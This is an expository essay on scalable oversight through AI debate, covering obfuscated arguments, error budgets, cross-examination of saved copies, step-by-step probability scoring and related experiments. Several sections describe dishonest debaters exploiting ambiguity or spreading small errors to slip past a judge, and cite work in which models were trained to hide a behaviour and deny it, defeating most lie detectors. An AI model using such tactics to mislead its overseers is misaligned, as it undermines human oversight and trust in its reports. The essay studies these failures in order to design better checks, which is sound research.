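In an argument of 1,024 steps, 100 random checks have a 9 percent chance of finding a failure if one step is bad, 63 percent if ten are bad, and more than 99.99 percent if a hundred are bad. Random checks don't work when every step passes. In the pipeline example, every length is within the judge's tolerance, so the chance of finding a failure is zero even if the judge checks all 1,024 sections.

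The judge can do better by measuring the errors instead of only accepting or rejecting each length. Suppose the errors average one centimetre and typically vary by a centimetre from section to section. After measuring 100 random sections precisely, the judge would know the average error to within about a millimetre. Over all 1,024 sections, the total error would be about ten metres, give or take one. The judge could then reject the total without finding a single unacceptable section.

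Mathematicians have also found a way to rewrite an ordinary proof so that a single false step produces many errors, which makes reading just three randomly chosen bits a meaningful check. This result is called the *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs").

Polynomials show how this is possible. Two different polynomials of degree 999 or less agree at no more than 999 points. Suppose a prover finds the polynomial of degree 999 or less that passes through 1,000 given numbers, and lists its values at a million points. If one of the original numbers is wrong, at least 999,001 of the listed values will be wrong. Comparing one random value with the correct list would expose the error at least 99.9 percent of the time. The theorem needs further tests because a judge usually has no correct list.

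This method needs an exact mathematical description of what counts as a correct step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that human judgement has no such description. We can ask people whether a study has a clear flaw, but we can't rewrite their judgement as algebra, and the PCP theorem is false for proofs that depend on such a black box. The method also has no falsehood to multiply when every step is acceptable. But if an exact calculation had an error budget, a step that exceeded its limit would be a definite falsehood that the method could multiply.

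### How sensitive is the conclusion to small errors?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly reduce the judge's work by having two debaters compete. In their simplest procedure, one debater writes out every step of the reasoning, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The judge's work therefore doesn't increase with the length of the reasoning.

People don't always give the same answer, however. Suppose a debater reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn has to leave out studies with clear flaws, and three quarters of people would consider a particular study flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the debater state this probability, and a random number then decides the answer for that step. Each debater contributes to the random number without knowing the other's contribution, so neither can choose a convenient result. This prevents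 the trick that Irving and colleagues worried about, in which a debater picks a plausible answer at every step to reach an improbable conclusion.

He can still misstate each probability slightly. In reasoning with $T$ steps, changes of about $1/T$ in the individual probabilities can add up to a large change in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring that the conclusion not be too sensitive to such changes. Let $M$ be the procedure that the debater follows, $O$ the way people really answer questions, and $O'$ any slightly different way of answering them. The procedure is *$K$-Lipschitz* if

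$$\bigl|P[M^{O}=1]-P[M^{O'}=1]\bigr|<K\,\sup_z\bigl|P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\bigr|.$$

The left side is the change in the probability that the procedure ends in "yes". The right side is $K$ times the largest change in the probability of "yes" for any single question $z$. $K$ is at most roughly the number of steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare asking for a population's average answer to a yes-or-no question with asking whether the number of people who say yes is odd or even. Small errors in people's answers have little effect on the average, but one wrong answer reverses the odd-or-even result. With 1,000 people and an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error for each, we would get the right odd-or-even result only 57 percent of the time. The researchers consider it almost meaningless to ask such a question when the answers are uncertain.

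When she disputes a step, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether their answers match the probability her opponent stated to within $1/(600K)$. Errors in the steps are magnified by at most a factor of $K$ in the conclusion, so all the misstatements that pass this check can together shift the conclusion's probability by less than 1 percent. This is another error budget, with $K$ in place of the number of steps. If many errors have little combined effect, the judge can use a much wider tolerance than a budget based on the number of steps would allow.

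A narrow tolerance requires a large sample. The number of human answers grows with $K^2$, so the method saves nothing once $K$ reaches about $\sqrt{T}$. Even for $K=1$, the published procedure requires about 20 million answers about the disputed step. A practical version could probably use far fewer, since constants in proofs are often larger than necessary, but it would still need a hundred times as many for $K=10$ as for $K=1$.

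### What limited computing power changes

Researchers compare forms of debate by the classes of problems each can solve. The table assumes that the judge can only do calculations whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

| Who helps the judge | Class | Questions that the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | P | Those the judge can answer quickly |
| One arguer who writes a proof | NP | Those with a proof that the judge can check quickly |
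| The same, with random checks allowed | MA | Those with a short proof that random checks rarely misjudge |
| Two debaters with unlimited computing power | PSPACE | Those solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes |
| The same, with cross-examination | NEXP | Those whose proofs may be exponentially long |

Irving and colleagues showed that ideal debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, and Barnes and Christiano extended this to NEXP by letting debaters question copies of each other. In principle, a debate of about 100 rounds could then settle a dispute about a simulation with $2^{100}$ steps, which no computer could run in full.

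These results assume that the honest debater always knows which half of her opponent's argument is false. A debater with unlimited computing power can work this out, but a real one may be unable to, and her opponent can choose an argument for which she can't. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only quick calculations, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. The argument then has to be short enough for someone to write out in full and check. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could justify huge arguments by exploring small parts of them, but came to think this was too optimistic.

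Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limit on length. Their honest debater needs only slightly more computing time than it takes to write out the reasoning, even if her opponent has unlimited computing power. Their method saves the judge's time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers going further by expanding only the steps that someone disputes. If each of a million steps stands for a million smaller ones, the whole argument has a trillion steps, but debaters who expand one disputed step would write out only two million. This saving disappears if neither debater knows which of the million steps is wrong, because the honest one may then have to expand them all.

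If an argument contains a single hidden error, an honest debater with more computing power could search until she found the false step. Extra computing power would not help her with the pipeline, because even if she knew the exact length of every section, she could not name one that the judge would reject.

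## What can cross-examination find?

When a recursive debate moves to a sub-claim, the debater who made the argument learns which part of it his opponent is attacking. If his words were ambiguous, he can then choose the meaning that makes that part true. *Writeup*, a 2020 report on the physics debates by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, introduced *cross-examination* to prevent this. The opponent questions copies of the debater who do not know which sub-claim the debate moved to and cannot confer.

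### Questioning a saved copy

If the debaters are AI systems, the organisers can save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later pick any earlier claim, objection or answer and ask the copy saved at that moment what it meant. Under the 2020 rules, the question and answer are limited to 200 characters each. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

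If copies of a dishonest debater all define a term the same way, he is committed to that meaning, and his opponent can attack whichever step it makes false. If their definitions differ, she can show the judge the contradiction. If each copy independently has an even chance of contradicting something he has said, putting one question to each of ten copies will produce at least one contradiction 99.9 percent of the time.

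*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a version in which a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate at any point and ask whether a statement is true or false. The answer then counts in the main debate.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes. In the first, the debaters tell each other in advance how they would answer likely questions. If an answer still surprises one of them, they go back to the round it concerns, settle the answer and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

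The second substitute uses teams of two. When an opponent questions a debater about an earlier statement, the debater's partner reads the debate only up to that statement and answers the same question. The opponent's partner then sees both answers, and their team wins the debate if he correctly guesses which one came from the debater's partner. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this when they published it. In their later update, Barnes and Christiano describe a simpler form in which the debater's partner just answers the questions. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean.

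### Counting the number 5 twice

In one of Barnes and colleagues' examples, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to his claim that five of them are no larger than 10, when only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7). Suppose he argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The first count is right, but the second is right only if "between" includes 5, in which case his total counts 5 twice.

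| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | "There are two primes between 5 and 10" | Adding the two counts |
|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | True (5 and 7) | Wrong, because it counts 5 twice |
| Excludes 5 | False (only 7) | Right |

He can say that he meant "between 5 and 10" to include 5 if his opponent disputes the count, or to exclude it if she disputes the addition. So before choosing which step to dispute, she asks a copy of him to define the phrase using the signs for "less than", "greater than" and "equal to". In the published example, he answers that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10, so she disputes the count and wins. If he had included 5, she would have disputed the addition.

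Cross-examination reveals a conflict between two steps, each of which is correct on one reading. Nobody can say which step is false until the debater commits to a meaning.

### An iceberg with and without its air

The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. When the air escapes, the water level stays the same, because the displacement depends only on the iceberg's weight, which barely changes. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

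If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, because more of the ice is now under water. But the bubble no longer displaces any water, so the increase doesn't make the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase.

Barnes and colleagues suggest asking a copy of the debater whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If he says only the ice, his opponent attacks the inference that the water spills over. If he says both, she attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking. If he rejects both options, he can't later rely on a claim he refused to commit to, and she can rephrase the question and eventually quote his evasive answers to the judge.

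Honest debaters had tried to explain such shifts in 250 characters within the main debate, but this did not work reliably. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but gave no success rates, so the case for it in debates between people rests mainly on the reasoning above.

Each question settles only one ambiguity, and someone has to think to ask it. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes yes-or-no questions to test a language model's explanation of its own answer. In one case, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner was donating items and a Sikh guest was handing out flyers. When asked who was giving, the model wrote that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, then chose the Sikh guest. One of the program's questions was whether donating items is giving.

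Villa and colleagues tested the program on the model's answers to 20 starter questions. At least two of three human raters gave top marks to 45 percent of the best version's questions, meaning that the question could reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected answer. That version failed to produce a usable question 30 percent of the time. When a language model wrote the questions without the program's other steps, 38 percent got top marks. The language models in this test are now old, and current ones would probably write better questions.

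### A meaning that shifts a little at every step

A word can also change its meaning gradually. A health report might begin with a trial in which people who took "regular exercise" lived longer, end with a survey in which 80 percent of a town's adults take "regular exercise", and conclude that most of the town will live longer. The trial counted 300 minutes a week as regular, but the survey counted 30. Eight other studies connect the two, each using a minimum 30 minutes lower than the one before. A judge who thinks that half an hour a week makes no real difference will accept every step.

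A cross-examiner only needs to question two copies of the arguer, one saved when he described the trial and one saved when he described the survey. She asks each how many minutes a week count as regular exercise. The first says 300 and the second says 30. The judge can't treat these as the same, even though no two neighbouring uses of the term in the argument differ by more than the judge allows.

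Holding the arguer to one definition of "regular exercise" shows that the argument fails, but it doesn't identify a bad step. If he commits to 300 minutes throughout, the survey doesn't show that most adults exercise regularly. If he commits to 30, the trial doesn't show that regular exercise lengthens life. If he chooses 150, both steps are doubtful and he has to defend each of them.

Such shifts are easy to miss in ordinary reading. *RankJudge* (2026), a program that generates test conversations for AI judges, includes a type of flaw in which an assistant calls something the "primary factor" and later "one of several factors". A judge has to compare the two statements to notice it.

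Comparing the ends of an argument can find an error that grows from step to step. It would not have helped with the pipeline, where the surveyor made the same one-centimetre error in every section. Copies of the surveyor questioned about the first and last sections would have given the same wrong account of how to measure.

### What a consistent witness can hide

Cross-examination doesn't in general expose the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because the debater making the argument doesn't know where the flaw is. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-flowing water has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was confident that without friction the two had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine, but could not find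 the flaw in the Bernoulli argument. Questioning a copy of the dishonest debater would not have helped, since that debater did not know where the flaw was either.

Copies can also agree on an argument full of small errors. In another example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters can count certain numbers exactly in short intervals but can only estimate how many there are in long ones. Suppose both know that a long interval contains 10,000 of them, and the dishonest debater claims 10,064. To reach that total, he adds 32 to his estimate for each half, then 16 for each quarter, and so on. After ten rounds he has spread roughly 64 errors over 1,024 intervals, so most of his final counts are right. Copies that all raise every estimate by 0.64 percent would never contradict one another.

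Experiments confirm that consistent answers are often wrong. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) cross-examined 16 language models by asking each question 30 times as written and 30 times after an irrelevant opening sentence, then measuring how much the answers shifted. For example, a sentence about tourists at a castle preceded a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace.

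The table gives the chance that a correct answer was more stable than an incorrect one, for three of the six tests. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Test | With irrelevant sentences | Same question repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 92% | 86% |
| Short factual questions | 82% | 79% |
| High-school statistics | 60% | 58% |

Asking the models how confident they were gave no more than 54 percent on any of the six tests. Wu and colleagues therefore learned more from comparing separate answers than from asking for confidence, but in statistics the wrong answers were almost as stable as the right ones. All these questions were short, and a long argument gives a model more opportunity to be consistently wrong.

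A debater who knows he is lying may be consistent too. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked, and tested four lie detectors. Three of the detectors use a model's internal activity or the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and two of them rely on follow-up questions. When prompts told the original models to lie, these three detectors were right 81 to 85 percent of the time, averaged over lies and honest answers. On the trained models, their accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent, where guessing gives 50. The fourth detector uses a model's written reasoning and reached 82 percent, partly because Cooney and colleagues had checked the hidden beliefs by looking for them in that reasoning.

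One of these models had learned to treat the user as female. It used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentence into French, but when asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. A cross-examiner could have one copy translate the sentence, ask another copy the direct question, and quote both answers to the judge. A single translation might have feminine endings by chance, so the cross-examiner would need several.

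### Asking how large the errors are

Even when copies agree, the judge can learn from their answers how much error each step allows. Suppose the surveyor calls every length "accurate" and promises a total within one metre. He can then say that "accurate" means within five centimetres if his opponent disputes a section, and within a millimetre if she disputes the total. This is the same trick as with "between", and his opponent can prevent it by asking a saved copy what "accurate" means. Once he commits to a figure, she knows whether to dispute the total or a section, and the judge can use the figure to set the limits in an error budget.

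The opponent can also ask the debater whether he chose the higher or the lower figure each time he had to pick between two. If he always chose the higher one, his errors are probably in the same direction and will add up. But he can lie about this, and every copy of him can tell the same lie, so the judge needs some measurement to compare with his answers.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) worked out such a test in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* for the procedure of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In that procedure, a debater states a probability at every step and his opponent can dispute it. They consider a debater who shifts every probability slightly in one direction to hint at something the judge did not ask about. For example, while proving that a bridge is unsafe, he might choose evidence suggesting that the owners neglected it. Each shift is too small to fail the check on a single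 step and hardly changes his chance of winning.

They therefore let the opponent bring a second kind of challenge, over *drift*. Let $\hat p_s$ be the probability the debater stated in round $s$, and $\hat p_s^{\mathcal O}$ the judge's estimate of it from a sample of people's answers. The judge averages the differences over the last $W$ rounds:

$$D=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{s}\left(\hat p_s-\hat p_s^{\mathcal O}\right).$$

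Random errors largely cancel in this average, but shifts in one direction do not. The smallest constant shift that the drift test reliably catches is $1/(150K\sqrt{W})$, where $K$ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the steps. For $K=1$, a debater can shift every probability by just under 1/2,400 and still pass the single-step check. The drift test catches a shift of 1/2,400 with a window of 256 rounds, and one of 1/15,000 with a window of 10,000.

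Holland and colleagues prove that a debater who shifts his probabilities by at least the detectable amount wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim wins at least 60 percent. The judge has to estimate people's answers for every round in the window, which could take a lot of work. A successful challenge shows that a run of steps leans one way, but it doesn't single out any one step. Challenges also miss a debater whose shifts change direction often enough to cancel within the window.

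### When honest copies disagree

One reader of Barnes and colleagues' report proposed a simpler rule for teams, in which the questioner asks the debater and his partner the same yes-or-no question and wins outright if they answer differently. The reader also saw that a questioner could abuse this rule by asking something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well disagree, such as an elaborate version of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

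Readers discussed several repairs. Someone could judge whether a difference between answers matters, so that "dog" and "canine" count as the same answer. If dishonest partners agreed to always say "yes", the organisers could randomly reverse the question for one of them. Under the original team rule, a blind guess about who gave which answer succeeds half the time, so a team that expected to lose would gain by challenging without grounds. One reader argued that such a challenge should almost never win.

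The rule that lets a questioner choose which answer to quote makes this problem worse. If an honest debater answers an obscure question the same way 95 percent of the time, a questioner who asks it ten times has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one different answer to quote. Showing the judge all ten answers would help, because the judge could then distinguish one different answer in ten from an even split.

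In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) measured how often separate copies of a model disagree. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model group the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Even a coherent model may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference, so the researchers used short, clear questions with high stakes or an obvious answer, and let the models say that a question was unclear. Cross-examiners could follow the same rules.

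Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 1.06 positions per question on average, but each gave at least one conflicting answer on 6 to 29 percent of the questions. Models trained further on a narrow task were less consistent, taking up to 2.3 times as many positions. In 20 answers, one that had learned to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Training on debates alone might have a similar effect, which would make contradictions weak evidence of dishonesty. Mixing ordinary material into the training data restored consistency in the two cases Graham and colleagues tried.

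Copies may also disagree because the debater had not decided what he meant. In a Twenty Questions test from *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a model is told to choose a secret word and loses as soon as its answers contradict each other. It could avoid losing without choosing a word, as long as some word still fitted all its answers. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly questions whether models that say they have a number in mind have actually chosen one. Separate copies would expose the missing choice because they can't adjust their answers to one another, but they would also catch an honest debater who had used a word loosely. Private notes like those of the human teams would let him write down the meaning when he first used the word. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) argues more generally that language agents need a private working memory.

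Barnes and colleagues also worried about training debaters this way, because cross-examination rewards a dishonest debater for being unpredictable to its opponent but predictable to its own copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Since all four players think alike, any way for teammates to coordinate also lets the other team predict their move. They thought this game had no stable solution, so training might never settle on a way of answering.

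## What does a probability on each step reveal?

A judge who can't tell which step of an argument is wrong may still know roughly how doubtful each step is. A *step score* is a number, usually a probability, that represents how likely a step is to be correct. Accurate step scores can show that a long argument deserves little trust, but they help much less in finding its error.

### A hundred steps at 99 percent

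Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99 percent likely to be correct. The chance that all of them are correct is $0.99^{100}$, or 36.6 percent. In general, $N$ independent steps that each fail with probability $\varepsilon$ are all correct with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a short proof that this probability is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. An argument with $1/\varepsilon$ steps therefore has at most a 37 percent chance of being free of errors, and one five times as long has less than a 1 percent chance.

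Now suppose someone proves that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong. How likely is it that step 17 is wrong? We divide the probability that step 17 is wrong *and* some step is wrong by the probability that some step is wrong. But if step 17 is wrong, then some step is, so the first probability is just the doubt the judge already had about step 17. If $p_i$ is the score of step $i$, then

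$$P(\text{step } i \text{ is wrong}\mid\text{some step is wrong})=\frac{1-p_i}{1-\prod_j p_j}.$$

Once the judge learns that the 100-step argument contains an error, the probability that any given step is wrong rises to 0.01 divided by 0.634, or about 1.6 percent. The judge should still be more than 98 percent sure of each step.

The denominator is the same for every step, so learning that the argument failed multiplies each step's chance of being wrong by the same factor (here about 1.58) and leaves their ranking unchanged. If one step had scored 90 percent and the other 99 steps 99 percent each, the weak step would now have a 15 percent chance of being wrong and each of the others 1.5 percent. The weak step would still be ten times as likely to be wrong as any other, as it was before the failure, but a judge who blamed it would be mistaken 85 percent of the time.

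Dependence between the steps doesn't change the ranking, because it affects only the denominator, but it can make the product of the scores far from the real chance that the argument is sound. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that accurate probabilities for the steps don't guarantee an accurate probability for the whole. If ten steps are each accurately scored as 90 percent likely to be right, all ten are right 35 percent of the time when they fail independently, 90 percent of the time when they always fail together, and never when no two fail together.

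*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on long chains of dependent requests to software services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9 percent of the segments when it did them separately. If its failures were independent, it would complete about 35 percent of chains of 20 segments, but it completed 72.7 percent. One reason is that the test did not recheck every intermediate result in a chain. Another is that a model that handles the early segments of a task tends to handle the later ones too.

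### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in science in the early twentieth century. His *Physical Theory and Experiment* discusses a test of Franz Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Otto Wiener calculated that if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of light beams should produce alternating dark and light bands, but none appeared. Wiener's prediction also relied on other assumptions, including one about which kind of energy determines the brightness of light. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's claim by giving up that assumption instead.

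A failed prediction therefore shows that at least one hypothesis in a group is wrong, but not which one. Duhem thought that a physicist with a failing theory was like a doctor, who has to work out the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body, and unlike a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

Bayesian philosophers, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, reply that a failed prediction can still affect some hypotheses much more than others. Jon Dorling published a well-known example in 1979 and returned to it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). The example concerns the moon, which had been observed to be gradually speeding up. Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory, but the astronomer John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, and the theory no longer matched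 the observations. The prediction also relied on the assumption that nothing, such as tidal friction, was noticeably changing the earth's rotation.

Dorling supposes that a typical astronomer was 90 percent sure of Newton's theory and 60 percent sure of the assumption. If the astronomer had learned only that they were not both true, the formula above would lower these figures to 78 and 13 percent. But hardly any rival theory would have led him to expect the observation either, unless something was affecting the earth's rotation. Dorling estimates that the rivals that predicted it without such an effect had only 2 percent of the probability the astronomer gave to all rivals together. If the assumption was false, the observation was not very surprising under any theory. The second pair of rows shows what happens if the two starting figures are swapped.

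| Hypothesis | At the start | If he learns only that they are not both true | If he learns how the moon moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's theory | 90% | 78% | 90% |
| Steady rotation of the earth | 60% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Newton's theory | 60% | 13% | 56% |
| Steady rotation of the earth | 90% | 78% | 7% |

In the last two rows, the hypothesis that was more probable at the start gets nearly all the blame. This can't happen when a judge learns only that some step is wrong. In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed separating the two effects and counting as blame only the one in the third column, which follows from the falsity of the group.

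Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that Dorling has only solved the homework problem of finding probabilities that lead to the verdict scientists reached. Someone who swapped all the theory's probabilities with the assumption's would blame Newton's theory instead. On this view, answering Duhem's question of which hypothesis is false still requires showing which probabilities are justified.

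Dorling can answer part of this. His result depends little on how sure the astronomer was of the assumption. Even if the astronomer had been 99 percent sure of it, his confidence in Newton's theory would have fallen only to 75 percent, while his confidence in the assumption would have fallen to about 17 percent. But the result depends heavily on the 2 percent. If every rival theory had predicted the observation, the last column of the table would be identical to the one before it. Dorling says that the social sciences are usually like this, because a plausible rival that predicts the awkward result is easy to find there. Mayo is right that Bayes's theorem can't supply this figure. Mayo would blame the assumption about the earth's rotation only after a separate test had given positive evidence that it was false.

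The size of an error in the result of a long argument can help locate the faulty step. If a calculated weight is exactly 1,000 times too large, the most likely source is the step that converts grams to kilograms, even if such steps are usually reliable. A total that is 1 percent too low doesn't point to any one step, because small errors in many different steps could have produced it.

### Asking about each step in turn

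We can avoid assuming that the steps are independent by asking how likely each step is to be right *if all the earlier steps are right*. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses the rule that the product of these conditional probabilities is exactly the probability that every step is right.

Suppose exactly one of four steps is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The first step has a 1/4 chance of being wrong. If it is right, the error is in one of the other three, so the second step has a 1/3 chance of being wrong. The third then has a 1/2 chance, and if the first three are right, the fourth is certainly wrong. Multiplying the four chances of being right gives

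$$\tfrac34\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac12\times 0=0,$$

which is correct, because the argument is certain to contain an error. If we had given each step its own 75 percent and multiplied these as if they were independent, we would have concluded that the argument had a 32 percent chance of being sound.

The fourth step looks wrong only because it comes last. If we go through the steps in reverse order, the first one is "certainly wrong" instead, so which steps look suspicious depends on the order we choose. In an argument of 1,000 steps with one false step at an unknown place, the chance that a step is false, given that all earlier steps are true, stays below 1 percent for the first 900 steps and reaches 10 percent only in the last ten.

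Barnes and Christiano used conditional answers against dishonest debaters who relied on two claims, A and B, that could not both be true. Under the revised rules, an honest debater's answer about B assumes that her opponent's earlier answer about A is right, so she can give A 50 percent and B 0 percent instead of 50 percent each. This shows that she rejects the argument, but not which claim is false. If A is false, B may be true, and a judge who examines B on its own will find nothing wrong with it.

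### Rewarding honest probabilities

Debaters who state probabilities also need a reason to state them honestly. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98 percent likely to be true. The honest debater says 98 percent and her opponent says 99.99 percent. If the debater who gave the truth the higher probability wins, the opponent will win 98 percent of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to exaggerate.

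The solution is a *proper scoring rule*, which is a way of awarding points so that debaters expect the best score when they state what they really believe. The logarithmic rule that Barnes and Christiano used has this property. A debater who believes a claim with probability $q$ but states $r$ expects a score of

$$q\ln r+(1-q)\ln(1-r),$$

which is highest when $r=q$. In the example, the opponent finishes 0.02 points ahead of the honest debater if the claim is true and 5.3 points behind if it is false. On average he loses about 0.09 points per claim, although he still comes out ahead 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore wanted to train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their number of wins.

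A scoring rule deters one large exaggeration much better than many small ones. Suppose a debater believes that each of 100 independent steps is 99 percent likely to be right but states 99.9 percent for each. This raises the apparent chance that the whole argument is sound from 37 to 90 percent. If the debate narrows to one step and the judge settles only that step, the exaggeration lowers his score by 0.014 points on average. If the judge could settle whether the whole argument was sound, the same exaggeration would lower his score by about 0.87 points on average, roughly 60 times as much.

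### Turning step scores into a verdict

A judge who has scored every step still needs a rule for combining the scores. The simplest rule is to take the lowest score, which treats the argument as only as strong as its weakest step. Another is to multiply the scores. A third is to add up the doubts (one minus each score), as in Ernest Adams's theorem about premises and conclusions.

The chance that all the steps are right can't be higher than the probability of the weakest step, or lower than one minus the sum of each step's chance of being wrong. The product of the probabilities lies between these two limits and is exact when the steps are independent. All three values are close when most of the doubt is about one step, but they can differ widely when the doubt is spread across many.

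| Argument | Weakest step | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, one at 60% and the rest at 99.9% | 60% | 59% | 0.42 |
| 20 steps at 97% | 97% | 54% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 steps at 99.9% | 99.9% | 37% | 1.00 |
| 1,024 pipeline lengths, all certainly within the judge's tolerance | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The judge suspects one particular step in the first argument, and the result of every rule reflects this. If its steps are independent, the second argument is less likely to be sound than the first, but the weakest-step rule gives it a far higher rating. The third row shows how an argument with a hidden error looks to someone who has no idea which of its 1,000 steps is false. A cautious judge might give the same scores to a sound argument of the same length, and then no rule for combining the scores could distinguish the two arguments.

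The last row is the surveyor's pipeline. The judge is certain that each length is acceptable, so there are no doubts to add up, even though the total is ten metres too long. Such a score measures only the chance that a step's error exceeds the tolerance, not the size of an error within it. To reveal a diffuse error, the judge would have to score each step against a stricter standard, such as whether each length is right to within a millimetre.

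AI developers use similar rules to choose among several solutions to a mathematics problem after a trained model has scored each solution's steps. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared the lowest score, the product, the average and the highest score. The highest score did badly, since one good step can't make up for a mistake elsewhere. The average did slightly better than the lowest score, but the researchers kept the lowest because a single error invalidates a proof. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found little difference between multiplying the scores and using only the last one. These comparisons count right final answers to fairly short problems, so they are weak evidence about which rule would suit an argument with a thousand steps.

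Multiplying the scores also penalises longer arguments. Ten steps at 99 percent have a product of about 90 percent, and 100 such steps about 37 percent. This penalty is appropriate if every step can fail, but an arguer can avoid some of it by leaving out a step that the argument needs, as long as the other steps' scores don't fall much. One alternative is the *geometric mean*, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores, which is 99 percent in both cases.

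*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how much this matters by replacing one solution in each pool of 32 solutions to mathematics problems with a copy of another that had a step removed. Averaged over seven scoring models and two sets of problems, this changed which solution had the highest product 9.6 percentage points more often than it changed which had the highest geometric mean. The effect was small for one of the more recent models. When that model scored the original solutions to 500 problems from each set, the two rules gave different best solutions for 121 problems in one set and 216 in the other. The number of right answers was still 447 under both rules in the first set, and 372 and 369 in the second, because different solutions often end in the same answer. The geometric mean avoids rewarding omissions by ignoring the number of steps, so it can't show that small doubts have built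 up over a long argument.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested step-by-step judging with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

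The judges saw one step at a time, without the rest of the argument. Some said how likely a sub-claim was, given the quotations. Others said how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Ought analysed 49 argument trees with 207 steps in total, and at least four people judged each step. Of the main claims, 24 were true and 25 were false.

Ought used the weakest-step rule and accepted a main claim only if every step under it passed. A step passed if its judgement reached a set threshold. When the judges disagreed, a second setting determined which judgement to use, from the lowest through the median to the highest.

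Judges who saw only the main claims could not tell the true ones from the false ones, and guessed right for 20 of 51 claims. With the full arguments and the most favourable settings, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, *recall* is the share of true claims that Ought accepted, and *accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that were right.

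| Judgement used | Probability it had to exceed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the lowest (1st percentile) | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| Nearly the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| Fairly low (25th percentile) | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| The middle one (50th percentile) | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Ought chose the settings in the first row after seeing the data, and few other settings did as well. Rejecting every claim would have given 51 percent accuracy, so the last row is hardly an improvement. The experiment suggests that people can sometimes recognise a bad step without seeing the whole argument, but 69 percent probably overestimates how well the method would do on new reviews. Ought's staff also wrote the claims and the arguments, and picked claims that suited arguments of this size.

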